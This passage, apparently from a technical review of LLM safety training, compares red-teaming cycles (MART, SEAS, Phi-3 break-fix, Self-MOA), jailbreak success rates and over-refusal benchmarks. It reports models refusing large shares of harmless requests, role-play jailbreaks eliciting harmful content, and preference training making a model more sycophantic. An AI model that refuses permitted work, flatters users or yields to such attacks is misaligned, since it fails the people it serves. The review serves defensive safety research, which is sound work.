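*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the smallest figure, 50 safety examples. It studies reasoning models that lost some of their safety when researchers trained them on harmless reasoning problems. Mixing the 50 examples into that training was enough for a low attack success rate, though the model's reasoning still sometimes included justifications for complying. The examples were also restoring behaviour the model had learned before, so a model that never had safety training would probably need more.

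### Variety mattered less than expected

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also trained models on one to six topics and one to 12 attack styles. More variety sometimes helped, but not significantly, and the number of pairs had a stronger effect.

This seems to conflict with the evidence from WildTeaming, where a model trained only on direct requests still failed on most disguised ones. The most likely explanation is that WildTeaming started from a base model. The Llama and Qwen models already refused most harmful requests, so they may only have needed to learn to refuse disguised requests too, and a few disguises could be enough to teach that.

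Egida's disguises may also have been too similar for their number to matter much. Most are fixed templates, and a model trained on them might become more likely to refuse any request in an elaborate template. That would help against the nine test disguises, but less against an attacker who writes naturally.

### More training, more refusals

Every preferred answer in the Egida pairs declined or deflected a request, so a model could lower its loss by refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The researchers checked for this with OR-Bench, a set of about 80,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful, including a subset of about 1,000 difficult ones. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so the rates are approximate.

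Llama 70B's refusals rose sharply after about 2,000 pairs and passed 20% on both sets with close to 4,000. Its answers to open-ended knowledge questions also matched the expected wording much less closely, although its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. Llama 70B was the safest of the four models but also the most prone to over-refusal, so some of its safety probably came from a general reluctance to answer.

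The researchers describe the other three models' refusal rates as relatively stable. That is true of the full set, where Qwen 72B's rate went from 1.5% to 1.6%, but on the difficult prompts its rate rose from 10.2% to 17.0%, and Qwen 7B's rose from 17.5% to 24.0%. An increase of about seven points is a noticeable tradeoff for an 11-point or 15-point drop in attack success.

The team also trained two of the models on up to 100,000 examples. With 50,000, Llama 8B refused up to 35% of the prompts in the full set and 70% of the difficult ones, while Qwen 72B's refusals stayed stable throughout. The extra examples were unlabelled random samples from three other collections, so the quality of the data changed along with the amount. Even so, the first 2,000 pairs bring most of the benefit, so there is little reason to train an aligned model on tens of thousands.

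The team's advice against mixing ordinary preference data into the training looks premature. They found that the mixture made the models less safe at every proportion they tried, but they measured only attack success, so they could not tell whether the ordinary data would have prevented some of the refusals.

### Attack, label, retrain, repeat

The Egida models were trained once, on a fixed set of attacks. An older approach repeats the training so that each round targets the remaining weaknesses. In each round, an attacker model sends new prompts to the target model, and both then train on the labelled answers.

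Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of this cycle at Meta, described in *MART*. Their target was LLaMA-65B, an open model from 2023, fine-tuned on about 3,850 ordinary instructions and no safety data. The attacker started with 1,700 harmful prompts written by people. In each round, the attacker imitated the prompts that had worked before, and two reward models scored the target's answers for safety and helpfulness. The target then trained on its own answers that scored well on both.

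In most rounds the target gave one answer per prompt, so it trained only on prompts it had just answered safely, which is nearly the opposite of failure filtering. It still improved, probably because many of those prompts were similar to ones it had failed on. The target also needed few examples. When the researchers tried different score thresholds, the best ones kept only 272 answers, and looser thresholds that kept up to 688 did no better.

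The table gives the percentage of answers that the safety reward model judged unsafe.

| Test prompts | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, not used in training | 31.4 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Attacker's newest prompts | – | 29.7 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 10.2 |

On the hand-written prompts, human judges found that unsafe answers fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, a reduction of about half, compared with the 85% reduction calculated from the reward model's scores. The reward model also chose the training data, so the target model may have learned to exploit its mistakes. But people also found about twice as many unsafe answers as the reward model did from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which were not trained against it. The reward model may simply miss the kinds of harm that remain after safety training.

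Ge and colleagues explain that progress slowed once only about 10% of the attacker's prompts worked, because they could not easily collect enough data for another round. They suggest bringing in human attackers or other jailbreaking methods.

### A stronger attacker

In *SEAS*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a stronger attacker. Their target was Llama-3-8B, which they had taught to follow instructions using about 101,000 cleaned examples. In each of three rounds, the attacker wrote 25,000 prompts and the target answered each one five times. Llama Guard 2 labelled the 125,000 answers as safe or unsafe. The researchers picked 2,000 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt, and mixed them with 7,000 general pairs in the first round and 14,000 in each later round.

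They trained both the attacker and the target with DPO, so the attacker learned from its failures as well as its successes. Training the target only to imitate the safe answers for one round raised the attack success rate on the team's main test from 62.2% to 67.9%. One round of DPO on the same data lowered it from 62.2% to 21.4%, and two more rounds lowered it to 11.0% and then 7.0%.

That looks like steady progress, but the team also tested every attacker version against every target version. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

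| Attacker | Original target | Target after round 1 | Target after round 2 | Target after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| After round 1 | 88.2 | 59.0 | 14.6 | 7.1 |
| After round 2 | 91.3 | 90.6 | 51.5 | 24.9 |
| After round 3 | 95.2 | 97.1 | 92.9 | 74.0 |

The attacker's success rate falls from the start to the end of each row, so the target became better at resisting any given attacker. But when attacker and target had trained for the same number of rounds, the attacker succeeded 55%, 59%, 51% and 74% of the time. After three rounds, the target was no safer against an attacker that had adapted to it. MART's progress against its own attacker may therefore have been due more to the attacker's weakness than to the target's safety.

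Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct starts from the same base model as the SEAS model. Its attack success rate on the main test was 5.5%, close to the SEAS model's 7.0%. Against the final attacker, its rate was 17.7%, compared with 74.0% for the SEAS model. The second comparison is somewhat unfair because the attacker was trained against the SEAS targets, but two models with similar scores on a fixed test can differ a lot in how well they resist new attacks.

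### Would one large round do as well?

Diao and colleagues trained the original target once on the data from all three rounds. The success rate of attacks on it fell only to 26.8%, and they conclude that several updates work better than one.

Oddly, the single large run, with about 41,000 pairs, did worse than the first round alone, which reached 21.4% with about 9,000. The extra data may have been unsuitable, because the answers from the second and third rounds came from safer versions of the target and the original might rarely have produced them. The training settings may also have been wrong for a longer run. The experiment is good evidence for training on fresh answers from the current model, but weaker evidence that a well-prepared single round cannot work.

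On fixed tests, the first round accounted for most of the total drop, 74% in SEAS and 60% in MART. A developer who wants protection against familiar attacks could reasonably stop after one round, but even three or four may not be enough against determined attackers.

### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

Microsoft used a similar cycle for its Phi-3 models (3.8 to 14 billion parameters) but relied more on people. According to *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), the company assembled safety data, trained the models on it along with ordinary preference data, and ran automated tests. It then gave the most promising versions to an independent red team, whose findings determined what went into the next round of data.

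The red team imitated users who asked directly for harmful content and others who used public jailbreaks, encoded the request, or led up to it over several turns. A program generated many of the attacks and scored the answers, and the team checked the scores by hand.

After several rounds, the models gave 75% fewer harmful answers on average to the red team's prompts. Microsoft says the cycle addressed many more risks than a single fine-tuning job typically can. That is plausible, but the paper does not compare the cycle with a single job of the same size or give the number of rounds. The 75% figure could also overstate the improvement, because the red team's findings had shaped the training data.

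After the cycle, the models still refused some harmless prompts and answered some harmful ones. Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the harmful prompts in XSTest and 26.4% of the harmless ones, compared with 81.5% and 2.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A later model, Phi-3.5-MoE, still produced violent and sexual content when testers used role-play over several turns.

### Restoring safety that researchers had removed

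*Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, a 2026 paper from Samsung, automates the whole cycle with a method called Self-MOA. The researchers used four instruction-tuned models of 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They first fine-tuned the models on 15,582 harmful questions with harmful answers to remove their existing safety training.

In each of 15 rounds of attacks, one helper model varied 1,000 harmful prompts and another disguised them. The target gave several answers to each. Llama Guard 3 scored the answers for safety, and a 13-billion-parameter reward model scored them for helpfulness. The program paired the most helpful answers with the least helpful ones and used the safety scores as margins in MODPO, with 99% of the weight on safety. It trained the target again whenever it had collected about 1,000 pairs, which happened five to eight times, depending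 on the model.

On sets of harmful prompts, safety scores were 41.2% better on average than after the removal, and 17.1% better than those of models trained on about 70,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. According to the paper, Self-MOA used between a sixth and an eleventh as much data.

The claim that it is safer than training on PKU-SafeRLHF is shakier. Human annotators rated answers to 30 prompts per model on a five-point scale:

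| Model | Safety removed | PKU-SafeRLHF | Self-MOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.10 | 2.13 | 3.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2.97 | 3.67 | 3.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 2.43 | 3.37 | 3.83 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.77 | 3.80 | 3.67 |

Self-MOA's average is 7.9% higher, but the annotators rated the PKU-SafeRLHF version safer for two of the four models. The whole lead comes from Gemma 2, which PKU-SafeRLHF barely affected. Without that model, the averages are 3.60 for Self-MOA and 3.61 for PKU-SafeRLHF. Matching the larger dataset with so few examples would still be a good result, but 30 prompts per model are too few to confirm it.

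The study is more about restoring safety than improving it. As with Kumar and colleagues' abliterated models, traces of the earlier safety training may have made relearning easier. The paper compares Self-MOA with the damaged models and the PKU-SafeRLHF versions, but not with the models as originally released, so Self-MOA may not have fully restored their original safety. The researchers warn, based on early experiments, that results may differ for models that still have their safety training.

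Egida is therefore the main evidence here on models with their safety training intact. ARES adds some support, because it improved a released Qwen model by first repairing its reward model.

### Data, results and cost

The table sets these studies beside the Zephyr experiment. They used different tests and judges, so the results cannot rank the methods.

| Method | Starting model | Safety data | Labeller | Result | Reported cost |
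|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFPO, one round | Zephyr-7B-beta, trained for helpfulness | 1,500 pairs | HarmBench classifier and PairRM | Harmful answers fell from 37% to 11% | 10 minutes on four A100s |
| MART, four rounds | LLaMA-65B, no safety training | 1,700 hand-written prompts, plus generated ones | Two reward models | Unsafe answers fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, as judged by people | 16 A100s, time not reported |
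| Break-fix, several rounds | Phi-3, 3.8 to 14 billion parameters | Not reported | Automated scoring and a human red team | 75% fewer harmful answers | Not reported |
| SEAS, three rounds | Llama-3-8B, no safety training | 6,000 pairs, plus 35,000 general pairs | Llama Guard 2 | Attack success fell from 62.2% to 7.0% on a fixed test | Not reported |
| Egida, one round | Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, safety training intact | 2,153 to 6,410 pairs | Llama Guard 3 | Attack success fell by 11 to 31 points | Up to $3 (small models) or $20 (large) for training |
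| Self-MOA, five to eight stages | Four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, safety removed | About 1,000 pairs per stage | Llama Guard 3 and a reward model | Safety scores 41.2% better than after removal | Not reported |

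## Does the model start refusing legitimate requests?

The model does start refusing legitimate requests when the extra training contains only harmful prompts. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 1,200 prompts that it had sometimes answered harmfully, and its refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks rose from 22.4% to 83.8%. Mixing such harmless requests into the training undid a little more than half of that increase, but also reversed some of the safety improvement.

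### Why refusals spread

Suppose a training prompt asks for the steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents from an office, and the target answer is a refusal. The theft makes the request harmful, but the model can lower its loss just as well by learning to refuse anything about filing cabinets, or anything that starts with "Explain the steps". The loss would penalise that mistake only if the training data also included harmless examples with the same features.

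Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested this with an "uncensored" Llama 3 model. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from the training prompts and keep everything else. For example, a prompt about a filing cabinet became a request to retrieve the documents "legally and securely". The model refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests before training and all of them after training only on harmful prompts and refusals. The trained model also refused 96% of much looser rewrites, such as a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office. When harmless examples were given 80% of the weight in the loss, the model still refused 71% of the cleaned-up requests and 45% of the looser rewrites.

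### Testing for over-refusal

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote the 250 harmless prompts in *XSTest* by hand, 25 for each of ten ways a harmless prompt can resemble a harmful one. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), while others put violence in a safe setting, such as building a weapon in Minecraft. Most of the 200 harmful prompts are small edits of harmless ones. For example, one replaces the Python process that the user wants to kill with a person. A model that reacts to single words will treat both versions the same way and get one wrong.

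With its original system prompt, a set of standing instructions, Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 22%. In a typical partial refusal, it declined to promote harmful activities and then suggested ways to kill time at an airport. Without the system prompt, the rates fell to 14% and 16%. Developers should use the same system prompt when testing a model before and after training, or they may blame the training for a change that the prompt caused.

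XSTest is too small to cover many subjects. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of test prompts. Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote harmful requests and rewrote each one as five harmless ones, and three other models voted on whether the rewrites were harmless. Across 32 chat models, those that refused a larger share of harmful prompts generally also refused a larger share of difficult harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89).

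Results on the difficult subset need some caution, because a refusal is sometimes the right answer. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote could be harmful, which would be up to 1,440 prompts in a collection of 80,000. The difficult subset may contain a disproportionate number of these, since the researchers chose it from prompts that several leading models refused.

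Adversarially framed benign prompts are harmless requests written with the role-play, invented personas and long hypothetical set-ups of a jailbreak. These are the legitimate requests that a model trained on jailbreaks is most likely to refuse, and it could refuse them while still handling XSTest's one-sentence questions well.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that the classic over-refusal test sets were close to saturated for six newer models in August 2026. Over-refusal still occurs in some fields, however. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of harmless biology requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%, though the test used only 12 such prompts, each asked five times. Developers need harmless test prompts from the fields in which people will use the model.

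### The Self-Mined Hardness experiment

Gupta and colleagues sampled 64 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 5,000 prompts and found 2,388 prompts that it sometimes answered harmfully. They trained the model on the half with the highest harmful rates, all at least 9%, using its own safe answers as targets.

For comparison, they trained one version on a random half of the pool and a control on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts. They trained two more versions by alternating the harmful prompts with benign ones that were framed adversarially. For the benign prompts, they used answers in which the model had complied. They repeated the experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

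In the table, "attacks" is the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, "suspicious" is the refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, and "ordinary" is the refusal rate on plain harmless prompts. All figures are percentages.

| Training data | 8B: attacks | 8B: suspicious | 8B: ordinary | 3B: attacks | 3B: suspicious | 3B: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 | 20.1 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
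| Control | 12.8 | 32.4 | 4.7 | 11.8 | 17.6 | 4.1 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 | 1.1 | 90.0 | 55.1 |
| Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 | 0.9 | 91.4 | 43.5 |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 | 3.4 | 66.2 | 19.0 |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 | 6.8 | 52.4 | 13.7 |

Fine-tuning in general is not the main cause of the refusals. The control, which used only harmless prompts, raised the 8B model's refusals of suspicious-looking prompts by 10 points, compared with 61 for training on the hardest half. But the control also cut successful attacks on the 3B model from 20.1% to 11.8%, more than 40% of the drop achieved with the hardest half, which complicates the safety result for that model. The control did not improve safety in general, because it made both models worse on ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests. The 8B model's attack success rate on that set rose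 from 1.1% to 6.8%.

Choosing the hardest prompts made little difference without harmless data. When harmless data was included, training on the hardest half made the model about 3 points safer on WildJailbreak than training on the random half, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts that look suspicious was 14 to 19 points higher. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the easier attacks in the random half teach the model finer distinctions. This test has only 210 harmless prompts, so each refusal rate has a margin of error of up to 7 points, but the same pattern appeared on a second set of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks.

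The mixed versions refuse less than the versions without harmless data but let more attacks through, so Gupta and colleagues aren't quite right to describe the mixed versions' tradeoffs as strictly better. Which is better depends on who uses the model and how bad each kind of mistake is.

### Which version should a developer choose?

The next table applies the 8B model's rates to 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless requests that look suspicious.

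| Version | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 115 | 224 | 339 |
| Hardest half | 21 | 838 | 859 |
| Random half | 31 | 786 | 817 |
| Hardest half, mixed | 51 | 490 | 541 |
| Random half, mixed | 79 | 300 | 379 |

If both mistakes were equally bad, the developer should leave the model alone. Most developers would consider a harmful answer worse, so let $c$ be the number of wrongful refusals that would be as bad as one harmful answer. If a share $q$ of suspicious-looking requests is really harmful, moving to a safer version is worthwhile when

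$$c > \frac{1-q}{q}\cdot\frac{\text{extra refusals}}{\text{harmful answers avoided}}$$

with both counts taken from the table. Moving from the released model to the mixed random half adds 76 refusals and avoids 36 harmful answers, a ratio of 2.1. If half of the suspicious-looking requests are harmful, the move pays when a harmful answer is at least 2.1 times as bad as a refusal. If only 1% are harmful, it has to be 209 times as bad.

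| Best version | $c$ if 50% are harmful | $c$ if 10% are harmful | $c$ if 1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | Below 2.1 | Below 19 | Below 209 |
| Random half, mixed | 2.1 to 6.8 | 19 to 61 | 209 to 672 |
| Hardest half, mixed | 6.8 to 11.6 | 61 to 104 | 672 to 1,148 |
| Hardest half | Above 11.6 | Above 104 | Above 1,148 |

The random half without harmless data is never the best choice. A developer whose users are mostly attackers, or whose model could help someone make a weapon, might reasonably accept the hardest half. A ratio of 209 would be hard to justify if the harm at stake were only a rude joke.

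The case for extra training is even weaker for ordinary requests. The mixed random half version refuses 167 of every 1,000 ordinary harmless requests, while the released model refuses 45. If ordinary requests outnumber suspicious-looking ones by ten to one, those extra refusals far outweigh everything in the tables. None of these versions looks suitable for a general-purpose assistant, although a developer might use one where nearly all the traffic is suspicious.

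### Harmless look-alikes as training data

Gupta and colleagues' mixed versions suggest that the harmless examples should resemble the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, with 248 examples made from the cleaned-up training prompts. The table shows the results, in percent, for the uncensored Llama 3 model.

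| Test | Before safety training | With 22,000 ordinary instructions | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HEx-PHI | 84.6 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Refusals, difficult OR-Bench prompts | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Refusals, general requests | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| Refusals, school mathematics | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Refusals, SQL database tasks | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |

The matched examples did far better with about one-ninetieth as much data. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the starting level, but all the refusal rates they report for this model are above it. The matched examples also left the model less safe than Alpaca did on some tests. On SorryBench, another set of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 8.0% with the matched examples and 1.4% with Alpaca.

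*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides a ready-made dataset of harmless prompts that sound harmful, with 15,000 training examples and 1,100 test prompts in 44 categories. One model wrote the prompts, a second judged whether they were safe, and the researchers kept only those that at least one chat model refused. The training answers separate the safe and unsafe readings of the question, answer the safe one in detail, explain the risk in the other, and close with a caution.

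Researchers trained the Llama-3-8B base model on 12,000 ordinary examples, both with and without 1,300 added examples from FalseReject. The added examples raised the share of useful answers from 57% to 99% on FalseReject's test prompts and from 45% to 65% on difficult OR-Bench prompts. The model still handled every AdvBench request safely. The OR-Bench gain is the better guide to how the model will respond to new prompts, because the same process produced FalseReject's training and test prompts.

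Even that gain may be overstated. The "useful safety rate" counts a cautious partial answer as a success on both harmless and harmful prompts, so a model that gave vague, safe, partial answers to everything would score 100% on both. Developers should report the rate of full answers separately, because someone who asks where to buy a can of coke doesn't need a discussion of the unsafe reading.

### Does less safety training help?

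Stopping earlier is the simplest remedy. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 20,000 ordinary instructions and up to 2,000 safety examples. Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples were enough to make the model much less harmful, but with 2,000 it responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts. Llama 70B showed a similar rise in exaggerated caution in the Egida experiments.

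But no particular number of safety examples guarantees that a model won't over-refuse. Gupta and colleagues caused severe over-refusal with 1,194 examples, presumably because they mixed in no harmless ones. The training method matters too, since a model trained with SafeDPO refused about four times as many of XSTest's harmless prompts as one trained with Safe RLHF. Developers should test for over-refusal at several points during training and stop when the extra refusals outweigh the safety gains.

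### Rewarding a safe partial answer

The remedies so far are meant to help the model choose better between answering and refusing. A more ambitious remedy is to give it other options as well.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. Its example is a request for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge at a distance. OpenAI's earlier o3 model gave full instructions for one wording and flatly refused another that asked for the same information. GPT-5 withheld the specifications, pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered a circuit template without numbers.

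In the reinforcement-learning stage, one reward model scores an answer's safety $s$ from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness $h$ from 0 to 1. The reward is

$$r = h\cdot s$$

Suppose a flat refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, dangerous instructions score 0 and 1, and a general explanation scores 1 and 0.6. The rewards are 0.1, 0 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the explanation. Good alternatives and a clear reason for declining count towards helpfulness, so the model can still earn a reward when it should refuse.

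OpenAI trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. Human reviewers compared their answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's more helpful 30% of the time. Among unsafe answers to questions about biological risks, a model judge rated the harm moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's answers and 42.7% of o3's.

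This is good evidence that safe completions improve how a model declines, but weaker evidence that they reduce wrongful refusals. In the automated tests, helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than a point on a four-point scale. A flat refusal scores 1 on that scale and general safety advice scores 2, so politer and more informative refusals could account for most of that gain. The gain on clearly harmless prompts was small.

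Failure filtering removes pairs in which both answers are safe. In a final safety stage like Zephyr's, a developer could put some of these pairs back and use the helpfulness ranking to teach the model to prefer an explanation over a flat refusal.

More recent work changes the reward in other ways. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), refusing a sensitive but legitimate prompt earns 0.5 and answering it safely earns 1.5. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) adds a penalty for refusing harmless requests, but reports that giving this penalty nearly the same weight as safety made the model swing between refusing too much and answering unsafely. The model in *AUDITPLAN* (2026) has to identify the threat before it answers. A safe answer earns 2 points if the model identified the threat correctly and loses half a point if it didn't,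 so refusing everything is no longer a good strategy. *ALTSTEER* (2026) tries to make refusals more constructive without changing the decision to refuse.

In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) train a reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters to examine ambiguous requests instead of refusing as soon as it sees an alarming word. On harmful prompts, they reward the model both for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and for giving a safe final answer. They report that it balances safety and refusals better than other open models of its size. The method seems unsuitable where users can read the reasoning, because the reasoning would contain harmful material.

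Fine-tuning the model won't prevent refusals when a separate classifier blocks the request. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 items on the medical benchmark RareBench, each time before generating any text. The three other models refused none. Such filters can also block some kinds of task far more often than others. In *GlobeBench* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 refused 71% of the coding items and 3% of the games, and the cyber blocks came from separate safety classifiers. Developers should record classifier blocks separately, or they may retrain the model to fix refusals it didn't cause.

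### What AlpacaEval and MMLU would miss

Bianchi and colleagues' model with 2,000 safety examples in its training data was overly cautious on more than half of the XSTest prompts, but general tests did not reveal the problem. Its AlpacaEval score was 33.0%, compared with 30.2% without safety data, and its score on BoolQ, a reading test, stayed at about 77%.

If eight of AlpacaEval's 805 requests resembled jailbreaks, and the model's refusal rate on such requests rose from 22% to 84%, it would refuse about five more of them. Its score would fall by about 0.6 points, well within the margin of error. AlpacaEval would probably detect a model that had started refusing a third of ordinary requests. MMLU can miss even that, because testers often score it by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, which gives the model no chance to refuse.

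Refusals can also be mistaken for lost ability. Xue and colleagues' Alpaca-trained model refused 96% of school mathematics problems, so judging by accuracy alone, it would seem to have lost the ability to do arithmetic. Real losses of ability seem to be small when the training includes plenty of ordinary data. Adding FalseReject examples raised Llama-3-8B's MMLU score from 52.2% to 54.0% and barely changed its mathematics score, while the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, lost about 2 points on both tests. Gupta and colleagues didn't report tests of general ability, so it is unclear whether their versions lost any.

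Changes in style are easier to overlook. A model can answer every question correctly and still become tiresome if it adds a warning to every answer. Developers can check for this by giving the model ordinary requests before and after training, then comparing how long its answers are and how many contain an apology, a warning or a partial refusal.

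## Why put the safety stage last, and does its effect hold?

The main reason to put the safety stage last is that later training can weaken its effect. A last stage also takes few resources, and developers can aim it at mistakes the finished model makes. But somebody may still fine-tune the model afterward, and even harmless data can then bring harmful answers back. In recent experiments, a short repair removed most of these answers.

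### Safety can slip during ordinary training

Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is useful here because its developers released copies from several points in training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tests twelve of these copies, each with 7 billion parameters. The Instruct branch is an ordinary chat model, and the Think branch writes out its reasoning before answering. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to two sets of test prompts.

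| Version | SorryBench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the reduction in unsafe answers. DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both branches, and the reinforcement learning that followed lowered it again on SorryBench. On AILuminate, the final Instruct model still gave twice as many unsafe answers as it had before DPO. Each stage used different data, so these figures can't show that the order of the stages alone caused the changes.

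The cause may lie in the DPO data. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the preferred answer in 125,000 of the pairs came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Such pairs reward a more capable answer, which isn't always a safer one. The same study found that this stage more than doubled how often the model agreed with users just to please them, so preference training can evidently change behaviour that its developers weren't trying to change.

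Li, Zhen and colleagues found a much larger loss of safety in a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its stronger R1 model. One kind of attack had a success rate on AdvBench of 7.9% against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and 58.6% against the version trained on R1's reasoning. They conclude that this sort of training generally makes models less safe. But the effect varied, and Qwen3-8B became more resistant to the same kind of attack. Some of the other models they compared started as base models, which had little safety training to lose.

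Putting the safety stage last avoids these losses, at least until the model is released. Failure filtering also works best at this point, because any further training could change which prompts the model fails on. Someone who has only downloaded a finished model has to put the safety stage last, because they can't change the earlier training.

The drawback of putting the safety stage last is that no later stage can repair its side effects, such as a tendency to refuse harmless requests, before the model reaches users.

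### A separate last stage seems to be rare

Developers who publish their training recipes mostly mix safety data into the ordinary stages. The open models Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Olmo 3* (2025) has a section on each of these stages but none on a separate safety stage.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces part of Olmo 3's recipe. CoCoNot, a dataset about when a model should decline, supplies 10,957 of the 2.1 million supervised fine-tuning examples and 2,203 of about 150,000 preference pairs. The smaller Olmo 2 1B relies even more on supervised fine-tuning for safety. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that none of the sources for Olmo 2 1B's 378,301 preference pairs is labeled as safety data, though some pairs reuse safety prompts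 from supervised fine-tuning.

Microsoft's break-fix cycle for Phi-3 comes closer to a separate safety stage, but it too mixed safety data with ordinary preference data. The largest commercial developers publish less about the order of their training, so a final safety stage may be more common than it appears from the open recipes.

### Adding the failures to an earlier stage

A developer who still has the original data can add the model's failures to it and repeat a training stage. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes doing this with Zephyr-7B-beta, the model from the BFPO experiment. The paper's system is called HARM.

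GPT-3.5-Turbo generated roughly 128,000 test questions from a list of 2,255 specific subjects and six styles of asking. Zephyr answered 24,250 of them, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored each answer from 1 to 5 for safety. The 3,808 answers that scored below 3 became the rejected halves of new preference pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the preferred halves, under instructions to be both safe and helpful. The researchers added these pairs to Zephyr's original set of about 62,000 and ran DPO again, starting from the model as it was before preference training.

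They tested the result in five-round conversations in which an attacker model kept pressing after each answer. The new Zephyr's answers scored higher for safety, and it switched from a safe answer to an unsafe one less often. But it also refused 16.0% of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, up from 2.8%. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues say that the training did not cause exaggerated safety, and point out that GPT-4 refused 13.2%. Their conclusion seems too generous, because the training made wrongful refusals almost six times as common.

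Refusals rose even though HARM mixed in about 16 ordinary pairs for every safety pair. Zephyr's final safety stage had no ordinary pairs, so it might well have increased refusals more, although the two teams used different losses and different preferred answers.

HARM's second DPO run used about 44 times as many pairs as the 1,500 in Zephyr's final safety stage. The failures came from the finished Zephyr, but the run trained a new model from an earlier version. Neither team compared the two approaches on the same failures, so it is unclear which works better.

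### Starting in pretraining

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues start safety training much earlier, during pretraining. Their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, splits the pretraining text into segments of up to about 100 words and uses a small safety classifier to add a "Safe" or "Unsafe" label after each one. An unsafe segment also gets a marker that ends the text. A model trained on this material produces the labels as it writes, so it can stop when its own answer turns harmful.

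They tested the method on 1.7-billion-parameter models pretrained on 100 billion tokens of text. Their model recognised 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% for a model that learned the verdicts only after pretraining, but it raised slightly more false alarms. After further training on harmful examples, attacks succeeded against it 7% of the time, compared with more than 75% for two models that did not use the method.

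That result depends on the developer controlling the fine-tuning, mixing in some of the original training data, and adding a marker to each prompt to trigger the verdicts. Without these precautions, the attack success rate was 79.5%, so the method offers little protection for a model that anyone can download and retrain.

### Removing dangerous material

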